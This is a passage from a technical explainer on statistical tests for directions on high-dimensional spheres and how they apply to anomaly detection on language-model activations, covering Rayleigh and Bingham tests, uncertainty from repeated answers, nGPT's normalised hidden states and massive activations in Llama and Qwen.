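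These models can detect a vector at the usual angle from μ but in an unusual perpendicular direction, which the vMF must miss, but they need far more data. The example's 200 reference vectors contain 819,000 free coordinates, about a tenth of the number of parameters in a full Kent model. The normalising constants of the Kent and Fisher–Bingham models are also hard to compute at this size. A compromise is to let the spread vary along only r directions and keep it equal along all the others. This adds roughly r × d parameters, so ten such directions add about as many parameters as a mixture of ten vMFs has.

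## Tests on groups of directions and the spread of repeated answers

Each vMF score above applies to a single vector, while most of the best-known tests in directional statistics apply to a whole sample. These tests can show that a group of directions departs from some pattern, but not which directions cause the departure. The group might come from a day's prompts, the tokens of one text or ten answers to the same question.

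### The Rayleigh test

The Rayleigh test, which dates from 1919, checks a sample for uniformity, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Uniform directions mostly cancel when averaged, so a long average is evidence against uniformity. For n unit vectors in d dimensions with mean resultant length R̄, the statistic is

R = d · n · R̄²

Under uniformity, R approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. The usual derivation lets n grow while d stays fixed, so it does not obviously cover 500 activations with 4,096 entries each. Paindaveine and Verdebout (2016), in *On high-dimensional sign tests*, proved that the test remains valid there. The standardised statistic

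Z = (R − d) / √(2d)

approaches a standard normal distribution as n and d both grow, however fast one grows relative to the other. In their simulations the chi-squared thresholds were still more accurate than the normal ones, which reject slightly too often. The difference matters little at the width of a language model. The two 5% thresholds for R are 18.3 and 17.4 at d = 10, but 4,246 and 4,245 at d = 4,096.

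For 500 activations with d = 4,096 and R̄ = 0.1, R = 20,480 and Z = (20,480 − 4,096)/90.5, or about 181, so the test strongly rejects uniformity. But the vectors are only slightly aligned. The average cosine between two of them is 0.008, which corresponds to an angle of 89.5 degrees, and uniform directions would give an R̄ of about 0.045. With 500 vectors, the test has a 95% chance of rejecting uniformity when they come from a vMF distribution with a κ of only about 49, compared with 2,730 in the running example.

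Uniformity is therefore the wrong null hypothesis for activations that share even a weak common direction, because activations from ordinary text would fail the test as badly as suspicious ones. A later section discusses why activations share directions. Uniformity does make sense in some settings. Pham (2026), in *Exact detection threshold of the packing test*, gives the example of contrastive learning, which trains a model to place two altered copies of one image close together and unrelated images far apart. Ideally the resulting vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, so a departure from uniformity indicates a flaw in the training.

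Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2015) proved in *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives* that no test that treats all directions alike does better than Rayleigh's against weak vMF clustering. But as with the labelled detectors above, knowing one useful direction helps more than having a good spherical model. An analyst who knows the direction of the clustering in advance can project the sample average onto it. In the example, that reduces the κ needed for 95% power from about 49 to about 9, because noise in the other 4,095 directions no longer affects the test. The advantage grows with the fourth root of d.

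### Opposite clusters, close pairs and subspaces

If half the vectors lie near μ and half near −μ, their average is close to zero and the Rayleigh test does not detect the clustering. The standard model for this is the Watson distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(κ(μᵀx)²). Because x and −x are equally likely under this distribution, the Rayleigh test does not detect it at any κ. Activations could easily show a similar pattern after an analyst subtracts their mean, for example if favourable and unfavourable film reviews end up on opposite sides of the centre.

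The Bingham test covers this case. It uses the matrix T, the average of xxᵀ over the sample, whose eigenvalues all equal 1/d under uniformity. *Frame theory in directional statistics* (2011) gives the statistic as

B = ½ d(d + 2) · n · (trace(T²) − 1/d)

with a chi-squared distribution on (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 degrees of freedom, which is 8,390,655 at d = 4,096. As *On the power of axial tests of uniformity on spheres* (2019) explains, the test rejects when the eigenvalues vary too much. It therefore responds both to vectors that crowd along an axis and to vectors that avoid one.

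*A unified approach to goodness-of-fit testing for spherical and hyperspherical data* (2023) compares the Rayleigh and Bingham tests in simulations on the ordinary sphere. With two equal and opposite vMF clusters, each with κ = 2, the Rayleigh test rejected uniformity in 6% of samples, barely above its 5% false positive rate, and the Bingham test in 63%. With a single cluster and κ = 1, the Rayleigh test rejected in 93% of samples and the Bingham test in 9%. When the opposite clusters held 25% and 75% of the points, the Rayleigh test's rejection rate rose to 77%, because the averages of the two clusters no longer cancelled.

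Uniformity is still a poor null hypothesis under the Bingham test. If one direction carries 10% of the total squared length of 500 activations and the rest is spread evenly, the standardised Bingham statistic is around 10,000.

The Rayleigh and Bingham tests belong to the Sobolev family, which splits a distribution on the sphere into levels of increasingly fine detail, much as Fourier analysis splits a sound into frequencies. The Rayleigh test uses only the first level and the Bingham test only the second. *Addressing parity blindness of data-driven Sobolev tests on the hypersphere* (2026) points out that any version with finitely many levels must miss some departures from uniformity. In *Data-driven Sobolev tests of uniformity on compact Riemannian manifolds*, Jupp (2008) chose the number of levels from the data and proved that, for a fixed dimension, the resulting test detects every kind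 of departure given enough data.

The packing test uses only the pair of directions with the largest absolute cosine. It is based on results in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013). Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Among 500 uniform directions at d = 4,096, the most extreme of the 124,750 pairs is typically only 4 degrees from a right angle, and a 5% test rejects uniformity at about 4.5 degrees. The test would easily detect two near-duplicate prompts, even though they add only about 0.2 to the Rayleigh Z.

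The packing test is poor at detecting a weak tendency shared by the whole sample. Pham proved that to detect vMF clustering, the packing test needs a κ of the order of d^(3/4)/(log n)^(1/4), while the Rayleigh test needs only d^(3/4)/√n, so extra data hardly helps the packing test. Pham's formula for the packing test's power implies that it would need a κ of about 500 in the example, ten times what the Rayleigh test needs.

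*Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres* (Jiang and Pham, 2025) uses all the pairwise angles. It proves that if the cosine between two independent draws has the distribution expected under uniformity, the draws are uniform. Its test finds the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions of the cosines. With 500 vectors, a gap of 0.004 is enough to reject uniformity at the 5% level. The table summarises the paper's comparison, where "best rate" means that no test can detect a fundamentally weaker signal.

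| Test | One cluster (vMF) | Both ends of an axis (Watson) | Points confined to a subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh | best rate | blind | unreliable |
| Bingham | slower | best rate when n is much larger than d | best rate |
| Packing | slower | slower | slower |
| All pairwise angles | best rate | best rate | best rate |

They also constructed a case that all three older tests miss. It consists of d + 1 tiny clusters whose centres are all equally far apart, so the directions average to about zero, no axis stands out and, if d is much larger than n², no two sampled points are likely to be close. The new test still detects it. The trade-off for this generality is slightly lower power in simulations with n = d = 80, compared with the Rayleigh test on vMF data and the Bingham test on subspaces.

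Even the best rate can be too slow to be useful. According to Jiang and Pham's power formula for subspaces, the Bingham test with 500 vectors reaches 95% power only when about 54 of the 4,096 dimensions are missing. It would not detect the loss of the single dimension that LayerNorm removes.

### Comparing a new batch with a reference batch

For monitoring a model, it is more useful to test whether a new batch of activations differs from a reference batch. The null hypothesis is that both batches come from the same distribution, which doesn't have to be uniform.

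Batches can reveal shifts that are hard to detect in single vectors. In the earlier example with d = 4,096 and κ = 2,730, moving the centre by 5 degrees gave a one-class AUROC of only 0.55. But the squared distance between the average of 200 shifted vectors and the average of 200 reference vectors exceeds its chance level by about 11 standard deviations. With only 20 shifted vectors, the excess is about two standard deviations.

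The classical test for equal mean directions is due to Watson. *False discovery rate analysis of brain diffusion direction maps* (2008) used a version of it to compare the orientation of nerve fibres between two groups of people. For ordinary directions, let R₁ and R₂ be the lengths of the two batches' vector sums, R the length of the sum over both, and n the total number of vectors. The statistic is

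F = (n − 2)(R₁ + R₂ − R) / (n − R₁ − R₂)

If the batches point in different directions, their sums partly cancel, so R falls below R₁ + R₂. The test assumes that both batches have the same κ and that κ is high. Under these assumptions, F follows an F distribution with d − 1 and (n − 2)(d − 1) degrees of freedom.

The test requires high concentration. For two batches of 200 vectors from the same example distribution, R₁ and R₂ are each about 100.75 and R is about 200.75, so F = 398 × 0.746/198.5, or about 1.50. Under the F distribution, the value should be near 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.022, so the test would wrongly indicate a very large difference between two identical sources. In general, F centres on about (1 + R̄)/(2R̄), where R̄ is the resultant length of the distribution, and this is close to 1 only if the vectors nearly coincide.

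High-dimensional tests exist for the simpler problem of comparing a batch with a fixed direction, such as the centre of a very large reference set. *High-dimensional tests for spherical location and spiked covariance* (2014) modifies Watson's one-sample statistic for this problem. Paindaveine and Verdebout remove each vector's component along the fixed direction, rescale the remainder to length 1 and apply the Rayleigh test. Their method does not require a vMF distribution, but the remainders must point equally often in every direction. If one direction accounts for 10% of the remainders' squared length, a nominal 5% test rejects about 24% of normal batches.

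Two batches can also have the same mean direction but differ in spread. *Local powers of optimal one- and multi-sample tests for the concentration* (2013) develops tests for equal concentration κ that allow the mean directions to differ. The tests assume independent vectors from vMF distributions, so a rejection may mean only that the vMF model is wrong.

A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions. The analyst measures the difference between the two batches, then repeatedly shuffles the batch labels and measures again to see how large a difference arises by chance. The measure could be the distance between the two averages, or one of those in *A unified framework for multivariate two-sample and k-sample kernel-based quadratic distance goodness-of-fit* (2024), such as the energy distance. The energy distance compares typical distances between points in different batches with typical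 distances between points in the same batch, so it can also detect differences in spread and shape.

Shuffling individual vectors does not solve the problem, noted above, that tokens from one text are dependent. Suppose 500 tokens come from ten texts, 50 from each. Tokens from the same text have an average cosine of 0.1, and the texts' own directions are uniform and independent. The Rayleigh Z would average about 220, although the texts share no direction at all. In a two-batch comparison, the analyst should therefore shuffle whole texts. (Paindaveine and Verdebout also extend a test for dependence between successive directions to high dimensions, which could serve as a check on consecutive tokens.)

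### Directional Concentration Uncertainty

Repeated answers to one question avoid this problem, since a model can generate each answer independently. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of such answers to predict errors. The method, DCU, generates ten answers to a prompt, converts each into a vector, scales the vectors to length 1 and fits a vMF distribution to them. The uncertainty score is 1/κ. If the model gives ten very different answers, κ is low and the first answer is more likely to be wrong.

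The vectors come from separate embedding models that encode finished texts, not from the hidden activations of the model that answers. DCU therefore also works on models whose internals are inaccessible. The embedding model is e5-large-v2 for the text tasks and CLIP's text encoder for questions about images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest applying DCU to hidden states in future work on AI agents.

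The baseline is semantic entropy, an established method that uses a language model to group answers with the same meaning and then measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. The text tasks used 300 questions each from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, and another 150 questions, with images, came from ScienceQA. The AUROC measures how well each score separates wrong first answers from correct ones.

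| Task | Model | DCU | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| TriviaQA | Falcon-7B | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| SQuAD | Falcon-7B | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| NQ-Open | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| NQ-Open | Falcon-7B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
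| ScienceQA | Gemma-3-4B | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ScienceQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Semantic entropy did better than DCU in six of the nine text comparisons, with an average AUROC of 0.69 against 0.66. The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.11, so most of the individual differences could be noise. DCU's clearest win was with LLaVA on ScienceQA, where the prompt demanded long answers with reasoning. Semantic entropy works less well on such answers because two long explanations rarely imply each other in full. But the CLIP encoder used for DCU's score was also used to grade the answers, by matching the first answer to the nearest multiple-choice option. An encoder error could affect both the score and the label, so this result needs a check with independent grading.

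The vMF distribution contributes nothing to these AUROCs. With N answers whose average pairwise cosine is c,

R̄² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) · c

With ten answers, an average cosine of 0.9 gives R̄² = 0.91, and an average cosine of 0.8 gives R̄² = 0.82. In the 1,024 dimensions of e5-large-v2, the estimates of κ are about 10,800 and 5,100. Since κ always rises with R̄, and R̄ rises with the average cosine c, ranking prompts from highest to lowest 1/κ gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest c.

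The average cosine also doesn't show how the answers are spread. Suppose five answers name one city and five name another, with a cosine of 1 within each group and 0.8 between groups. The average over the 45 pairs is 0.89. Ten full-sentence paraphrases naming a single city could have the same average and would get the same κ, although the answers conflict only in the first case. Semantic entropy would separate the two cases if it grouped the answers correctly. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) measures spread by the volume of a region enclosing the normalised answer vectors after reducing their dimension. None of these methods can detect a model that confidently gives the same false answer every time.

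### The small-sample bias of κ

The upward bias in fitted values of κ is large with only ten vectors. Even if the ten are uniformly random, so that the true κ is 0, their average has a length of about 1/√10, or 0.32. The standard formula then gives a κ of about 1,440 at d = 4,096, and about 360 in the 1,024 dimensions of e5-large-v2.

This bias doesn't change DCU's rankings, because every prompt in a task has ten answers in the same number of dimensions. But the values of κ are misleading, and so are comparisons between samples of different sizes. At d = 4,096, five random answers give a κ of about 2,290 and twenty give about 960. Generating fewer answers for some prompts to save money would therefore make those prompts look more certain.

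Jabbar, Jiang and Popov (2026), in *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution*, proved that no estimator of κ is unbiased, whatever the sample size or dimension. The average value of any estimator must change smoothly as the vector κμ passes through zero, but κ, the length of that vector, has a sharp corner there, like the absolute value of a number. The square κ² has no such corner, and they construct nearly unbiased estimators for it.

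The squared resultant length of the underlying distribution has a simple unbiased estimator:

(N · R̄² − 1) / (N − 1)

This is the average pairwise cosine c again. For uniform directions it averages 0 at any sample size, so it is better to report than κ when group sizes differ. It can be slightly negative by chance. Converting it back into a κ would reintroduce some bias.

### Token homogenisation

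Group size also matters when the directions come from the tokens of a single text. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) used R̄ to study homogenisation, the tendency of a text's token vectors to become more alike as they pass through a model's layers. One suspected cause is that attention repeatedly mixes information between tokens. For instance, if many tokens attend heavily to the first one, they all take in some of the same information.

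They took 1,000 film reviews and had a language model rewrite each one twice, once with its most important phrase at the beginning and once with it at the end. They then normalised the token vectors at every layer of LLaMA-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen-2.5 7B and computed R̄ for each text. R̄ was notably higher in later layers. It was also higher for the rewritten reviews than for the originals across nearly all layers, and they interpret this as evidence that placing key words at the beginning or end increases homogenisation.

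The rise across layers is a more reliable finding than the difference between versions, because each text has the same number of tokens at every layer. Both rewrites raised R̄, so the rewriting itself could be the cause, and Yusupov and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may respond to such artefacts. The rewritten texts were also less predictable to the models. In LLaMA-3, perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is, rose from 15.9 to 17.8 and 19.2 for the two rewrites.

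Length could also contribute. In the paper's sample review, the original has about 107 words and the rewrites have about 95 and 78. If the underlying resultant length is 0.1 and each word counts as one independent vector, R̄ would be about 0.14 for the original and 0.15 for the shortest version, even with no real change in homogenisation. Comparing average pairwise cosines, or cutting all versions to the same number of tokens, would remove this effect.

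## nGPT, a language model with unit-length hidden states

In most language models, residual stream vectors can have any length, so an analyst who wants points on a sphere has to rescale them. In nGPT, NVIDIA's "normalized Transformer", every hidden state already has length 1. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *nGPT* to speed up training, not to detect anomalies. But it is the most favourable case for the von Mises–Fisher (vMF) model, because the architecture itself places hidden states on a sphere. If a single vMF distribution fits nGPT's hidden states badly, rescaling by the analyst can't be the cause.

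### One layer

nGPT looks up a unit-length vector for each token. Each layer then updates the hidden state h twice:

h_A = Norm(Attention(h)), then h ← Norm(h + α_A ⊙ (h_A − h))

h_M = Norm(MLP(h)), then h ← Norm(h + α_M ⊙ (h_M − h))

Norm divides a vector by its length and applies no gain. The attention block takes h directly as input, and Norm rescales its output to length 1 to give a target. The state moves part of the way towards the target in a straight line, which takes it inside the sphere. The second Norm then puts it back on the surface. The MLP block then does the same with its own target.

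Suppose h = (1, 0), the target is (0, 1) and every entry of α is 0.25. The straight step leads to (0.75, 0.25), which has length 0.79, and dividing by this length gives (0.95, 0.32). The state has turned by 18.4 degrees. A quarter of the arc would be 22.5 degrees, so the straight step only approximates movement along the sphere. Loshchilov and colleagues also trained a version that follows the arc exactly, which reached a similar loss but took 10% longer per training step.

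Each entry of h has its own learned, non-negative step size α, so a step does not usually point exactly at the target. In a 24-layer model with 0.5 billion parameters, the step sizes averaged 0.25 for attention and 0.37 for the MLP blocks. In a 36-layer model with 1 billion parameters, the averages were 0.20 and 0.32.

Because all weight vectors also have length 1, most of the dot products in the model are cosines between −1 and 1. This range is too narrow for the output scores. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a score of 1 for the correct token and −1 for all others would give the correct token a probability of only 0.02%. nGPT therefore multiplies the scores by a learned vector s_z, whose entries averaged about 61 in one trained model. With a multiplier of 60, a cosine of 0.3 for one token and 0 for the rest gives that token a probability above 99.9%. Similar vectors rescale the queries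 and keys that determine attention (s_qk) and the intermediate values of the MLP (s_u and s_ν). These vectors matter less. Fixing all three at 1 and replacing s_z with a single learned number raised the loss by only 0.4%.

### Training results

The main claim of Loshchilov and colleagues' original paper was that nGPT trains faster than an ordinary transformer. On models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, they reported that it reached the same loss with about 4, 10 and 20 times fewer training tokens, for texts of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens respectively. Each training step took 80% longer at 4,000 tokens and 60% longer at 8,000, so nGPT reached that loss about 5.6 and 12.5 times faster.

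The gain was smaller in a later, much larger test. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, used a hybrid model with 30 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of which are active for any one token. Some of its layers use attention, while others use Mamba-2, which carries information between tokens in a running summary. Its MLP blocks are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many small networks. The nGPT version reached the ordinary version's validation loss with about half the training tokens, though each step took about 6% longer. After a trillion tokens, its loss was 1.175, compared with 1.211 for the ordinary version. The paper also describes a dense model with 8 billion parameters, all used for every token, that was trained on 4 trillion tokens.

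The sphere may account for only part of this gain, because the nGPT models also had a new optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Loshchilov and Ginsburg warn that the comparison does not separate these effects. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) compares a similar pair of 30-billion-parameter hybrids, both trained with the standard AdamW optimiser. Their training losses at ordinary numerical precision were similar over about 500 billion tokens.

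Other designs with constant-length hidden states have mixed records too. Zhang and colleagues tested GeoNorm, which rotates the state along the exact arc, on models of up to 0.77 billion parameters. It had a higher validation loss than a pre-norm model in five of six settings, and in the sixth, the pre-norm model's training broke down. The researchers' own variants, which convert the size of an update into a smaller rotation, beat the pre-norm model in all the 24-layer and 36-layer comparisons.

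### What unit length guarantees

The first benefit for a detector is that nGPT's hidden states already have length 1, so dividing them by their length loses no information. The detector scores the same vector that the next block receives as input. In models with a learned gain, these two vectors can differ in direction.

The second benefit is that the state can't grow with depth, so late blocks don't lose influence as they do in pre-norm models. How far the state turns depends only on α and the position of the target.

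Some information about length does disappear earlier, inside the layer. Attention's raw output is shorter when the vectors it averages point in different directions than when they agree. Norm removes this difference before the output reaches the hidden state. An analyst who suspects that the difference might indicate an anomaly would have to record the raw output separately.

The hidden states could still form one round cluster, as the vMF model assumes, or ten clusters, or a thin band. The spread could also change from layer to layer, in which case a κ fitted at layer 10 would be wrong at layer 20.

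### How attention gathers tokens into clusters

There is a mathematical theory of how attention moves points on a sphere, and it gives reasons to expect several clusters and a changing κ. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of one text as particles and the layers as time. In their simplest model, which omits the MLP blocks and replaces the learned attention matrices with the identity, token i moves according to

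dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ), with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(β xᵢᵀxⱼ)

P removes the part of the movement along xᵢ, which keeps the token on the sphere. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, and β controls how strongly the nearest ones dominate. The weights have the same form as a vMF density centred on xᵢ with κ = β, but the tokens need not follow a vMF distribution.

In simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge in pairs much more slowly until all the tokens meet at one point. Geshkovski and colleagues also looked at ALBERT, a trained model that uses the same weights in every layer. Its normalisation gains are nearly equal, so its hidden states lie close to a true sphere. For one paragraph from Wikipedia, the cosines between pairs of tokens moved towards 1 over the model's 24 layers, and moved closer to 1 when Geshkovski and colleagues ran it for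 48 layers.

Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, apply the same kind of model to nGPT. They prove that, with probability 1, tokens starting at random positions eventually gather into one cluster, at a speed that depends on the step sizes α.

That seems to suit a single vMF distribution, but its κ would rise with each layer. Once the tokens are close together, attention gives nearly the same target for all of them. With α = 0.2, each token then moves about a fifth of the way to the common centre in each layer. This reduces 1 − R̄² by about 36% and raises the fitted κ by about 56%. Over ten layers, κ would grow nearly 90-fold.

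Real models have MLP blocks and learned weights, which can work against this collapse. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) adds a simple trainable MLP and random noise. It proves that in a deep enough network, under certain conditions, the optimal weights keep the tokens close to a clustered state through the middle layers. Near the end, the MLP can push them out of that state to reduce the loss. In such a model, κ would rise, level off and then change again in the last layers. The paper's simulations, with 64 tokens on a circle, show this pattern, but it was not tested on pretrained language models.

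Their equations also include a case where a single vMF distribution is exact. If attention is so weak that its exponential is almost linear, the tokens settle into a distribution of the vMF form, a constant times exp(κμᵀx). With stronger attention, the vMF form is no longer exact.

Two other results make a single cluster less likely. Language models use causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) reports that tokens then collapse into several clusters and stay there for a very long time, so a network with a few dozen layers may never merge them into one. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (Burger, Kabri and colleagues, 2025) shows that the outcome also depends on the attention matrix. In its model, reversing the sign of the matrix that determines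 what tokens pass to each other can turn attraction into repulsion, and Burger, Kabri and colleagues conjecture that in some cases the lowest-energy arrangement covers the whole sphere.

### From one text to a reference set

Each of these clusters consists of tokens from a single text, whereas a detector's reference set usually combines many texts. In the simplest model, the meeting point depends on where the tokens start, so each text could produce a cluster in a different place. The model of Isobe and colleagues has only two possible clustered states, at opposite points of the sphere. If half the texts ended up at each point, the fitted vMF distribution would be almost uniform, even though every vector would lie close to one of the two points.

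Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose a reference set in 4,096 dimensions contains two equally large clusters whose centres are 60 degrees apart, and each vector is about 18 degrees from its own centre. The overall mean direction μ lies halfway between the centres, and nearly every vector has a cosine of about 0.82 to it. This narrow distribution of cosines is much like what a vMF model predicts. But a new vector can also have a cosine of 0.82 to μ while lying about 44 degrees from each centre, well outside both clusters. A single vMF would give this vector an ordinary score, but a mixture of two would flag it.

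### Measurements of nGPT's activations

Few measurements of how nGPT's hidden states are distributed over the sphere have been published. Loshchilov and colleagues plotted the cosines between pairs of token embeddings, the vectors that the hidden states start as. The embeddings cluster instead of spreading evenly over the sphere, but this is weak evidence about hidden states after 20 layers.

The most informative measurement comes from *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit*, which studies the errors caused by rounding numbers to four bits in models with 3.6 billion parameters and d = 4,096. Each output of a linear map in these models is a sum of 4,096 terms, each the product of a weight and an activation entry. In nGPT, these products had an average correlation of 0.00132 across inputs, about 14 times the value in an ordinary GPT. Over 4,096 terms, this small correlation makes the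 variance of the sum about 6.4 times what it would be if the products were uncorrelated.

This is evidence against a single vMF distribution. If the activations scattered equally in all directions around μ, the products would be almost uncorrelated and the ratio would be about 1. Instead, the activations vary much more along the directions of the weight vectors than they would under equal scatter. The ordinary GPT's ratio of 1.4 is not evidence of equal scatter, because a few large entries can dominate its sums. The measurement is also limited because the linear maps inside a block take intermediate vectors as input as well as the hidden state.

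A unit-length hidden state can still have outlier entries. No entry can exceed 1 in magnitude, but an entry of 0.99 in a 4,096-dimensional unit vector is about 450 times the typical size of the others. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing how a transformer normalises can suppress massive activations. nGPT may well have fewer of them, but nobody seems to have published a count. In the four-bit study, rounding caused about the same relative error in individual activations in nGPT as in the ordinary GPT, so the entries in the two models may be distributed similarly.

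The two NVIDIA papers and the four-bit study do not report fitting a vMF distribution to nGPT's hidden states or testing an anomaly detector on them. A direct test would be to fit a single vMF and a mixture of several at each layer, using one hidden state per text, and compare how well they detect the same anomalies in held-out texts. If the mixture did clearly better, the problem would be the single vMF's assumption of one round cluster, since nGPT's hidden states are on the sphere by construction.

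## How activations in Llama and Qwen depart from the model

In ordinary models such as Llama and Qwen, the directions of the hidden states do not form the single round cluster that a vMF distribution describes. A few tokens with enormous entries cause part of this mismatch. They are easy to remove, but the rest of the mismatch affects every token.

### Massive activations

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, define a massive activation in the usual way, as an entry with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They recorded the largest ones in five models, averaged over 100 text samples. All of them occurred at the first token, in positions in the vector that did not depend on the text.

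| Model | Entry number | Value in early layers | Value written at the same entry near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 588 | −328 | 250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 788 | −301 | 300 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4743 | −1,211 | 415, then 824 |
| GPT-2 | 1591 | −450 | 170, then 277 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 458 | −9,057 | 9,178, then 2,688 |

The last column shows how the large values disappear. An early MLP block writes the value, the residual stream carries it unchanged through the middle layers, and the last one or two layers write a value of the opposite sign. In Llama-3.1-8B the two values cancel almost exactly. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) also finds Llama's largest values at entry 788, along with entries 1384 and 4062.

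An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* that Llama-2-7B has large entries on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops and underscores, as well as on the first token. They traced these entries to unusually large weights in the MLP block of the second layer. The weights produce extreme responses in a few neurons. The block then multiplies two such responses, and its last linear map sends the product to a few fixed entries, including 1415 and 2533.

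The layer where massive activations appear differs between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The RMSNorm before that layer's MLP has large gains on exactly the entries where the first token already has large values, so it amplifies the MLP's input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to one entry of that input, which switches on the massive activations once it passes a threshold. Some newer models replace most of their attention layers with linear ones that need less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds massive activations in these models too, with spikes before the attention layers and plateaus between them. An analyst should therefore look for the affected layers in each model.

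The most useful result for anomaly detection from Shi and colleagues is that the first token's hidden state in Qwen3-4B points in nearly the same direction for every input they tried. This holds from just after layer 7 through the middle layers, even though Qwen3-4B adds no special start token and its first token is whatever word the text begins with. The direction can therefore carry very little information about the text.

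### Artefact or function

Massive activations usually accompany attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever they contain. An and colleagues found that a token with massive entries gets queries and keys that match strongly but a small value vector, so a head can attend to it and add almost nothing to the residual stream. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, the massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama.

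Researchers disagree about whether models need the large values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with explicit learned attention biases never formed them, and another experiment that suppressed them while the attention sinks remained. On this view, the large values compensate for something the architecture lacks. But removing them from a trained model can severely degrade its predictions. When Raman and colleagues set the massive entries in the MLP's output to zero, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text rose from 6.9 to about 21,600.

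But in the same paper, zeroing the spike one step earlier, before the MLP's last linear map, raised perplexity only to 7.1, and Raman and colleagues report that this also eliminated the massive activations downstream. If so, the model can work without them, and the damage from the later edit must have another cause. GPT-2 hardly changed under either edit.

In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (June 2026), Vemula tested the artefact view by changing the architecture. An ordinary residual stream serves both as a scratchpad and as the source of the model's final prediction. If massive activations exist because these two roles conflict, separating the roles should remove them. Vemula's design has a scratch stream that blocks can write to and erase, and a second stream that they can only add to. By the end of training, the model predicts the next token from the second stream alone.

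Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters on the same data as ordinary models and compared the two kinds at similar loss. The table gives the results at 290 million parameters. "Outlier ratio" is the average magnitude of the largest entry divided by that of the median entry. "Start-token ratio" is the largest entry's magnitude on the first token divided by its average over all tokens.

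| Model | Outlier ratio | Start-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Ordinary, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams, answer stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, stronger pressure to write rarely | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier reappeared in the answer stream, where it was smaller than in the ordinary model but more concentrated on the first token. Penalising frequent writes to that stream increased this concentration. Vemula concludes that the feature is probably functional.

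The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the re-emergence itself. The map that carries content from the scratch stream to the answer stream starts training as a plain copy, and the outlier is at entry 22 in both streams, so it may have been copied across. Normalising the queries and keys also removed the concentration on the first token without measurably raising perplexity, which would be surprising if the model needed that concentration. Unlike in Llama or Qwen, the ordinary model's largest entry was about as large on the first token as elsewhere (a start-token ratio of 1.01).

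Someone building a detector does not need to settle this dispute. Deleting an entry from a recorded copy of an activation does not affect the model, so the builder only needs to know whether the entry varies with what the detector should catch.

### What one large entry does to an angle

Suppose two vectors with 4,096 entries both have the value 1,000 in the same position, and their other 4,095 entries are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared entry adds 1,000,000 to the dot product, and the rest add about 0, give or take 64. Each squared length is about 1,004,095, so the cosine is about 0.996 and the angle is about 5.2 degrees. Without the shared entry, the angle would be close to 90 degrees.

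If the other 4,095 entries were identical instead of unrelated, the cosine would be 1. The cosines for pairs of texts ranging from unrelated to identical therefore lie between 0.996 and 1, so the angle doesn't reflect most real differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, only two values exist in that range. A vMF distribution fitted to such vectors would have a κ of about a million, which would suggest an extremely tight cluster even though the vectors share only one entry.

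A detector could still recover the differences if arithmetic were exact and the large entry were perfectly constant, because tiny changes in the cosine would rank vectors by how far their other entries lie from the mean. But real entries vary, and raising the large entry by just 1%, to 1,010, changes the cosine with μ by 0.00004, about as much as the normal random variation of all the other entries together. Even a much smaller shared entry of 64 is enough to produce an average cosine of 0.5.

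### Anisotropy

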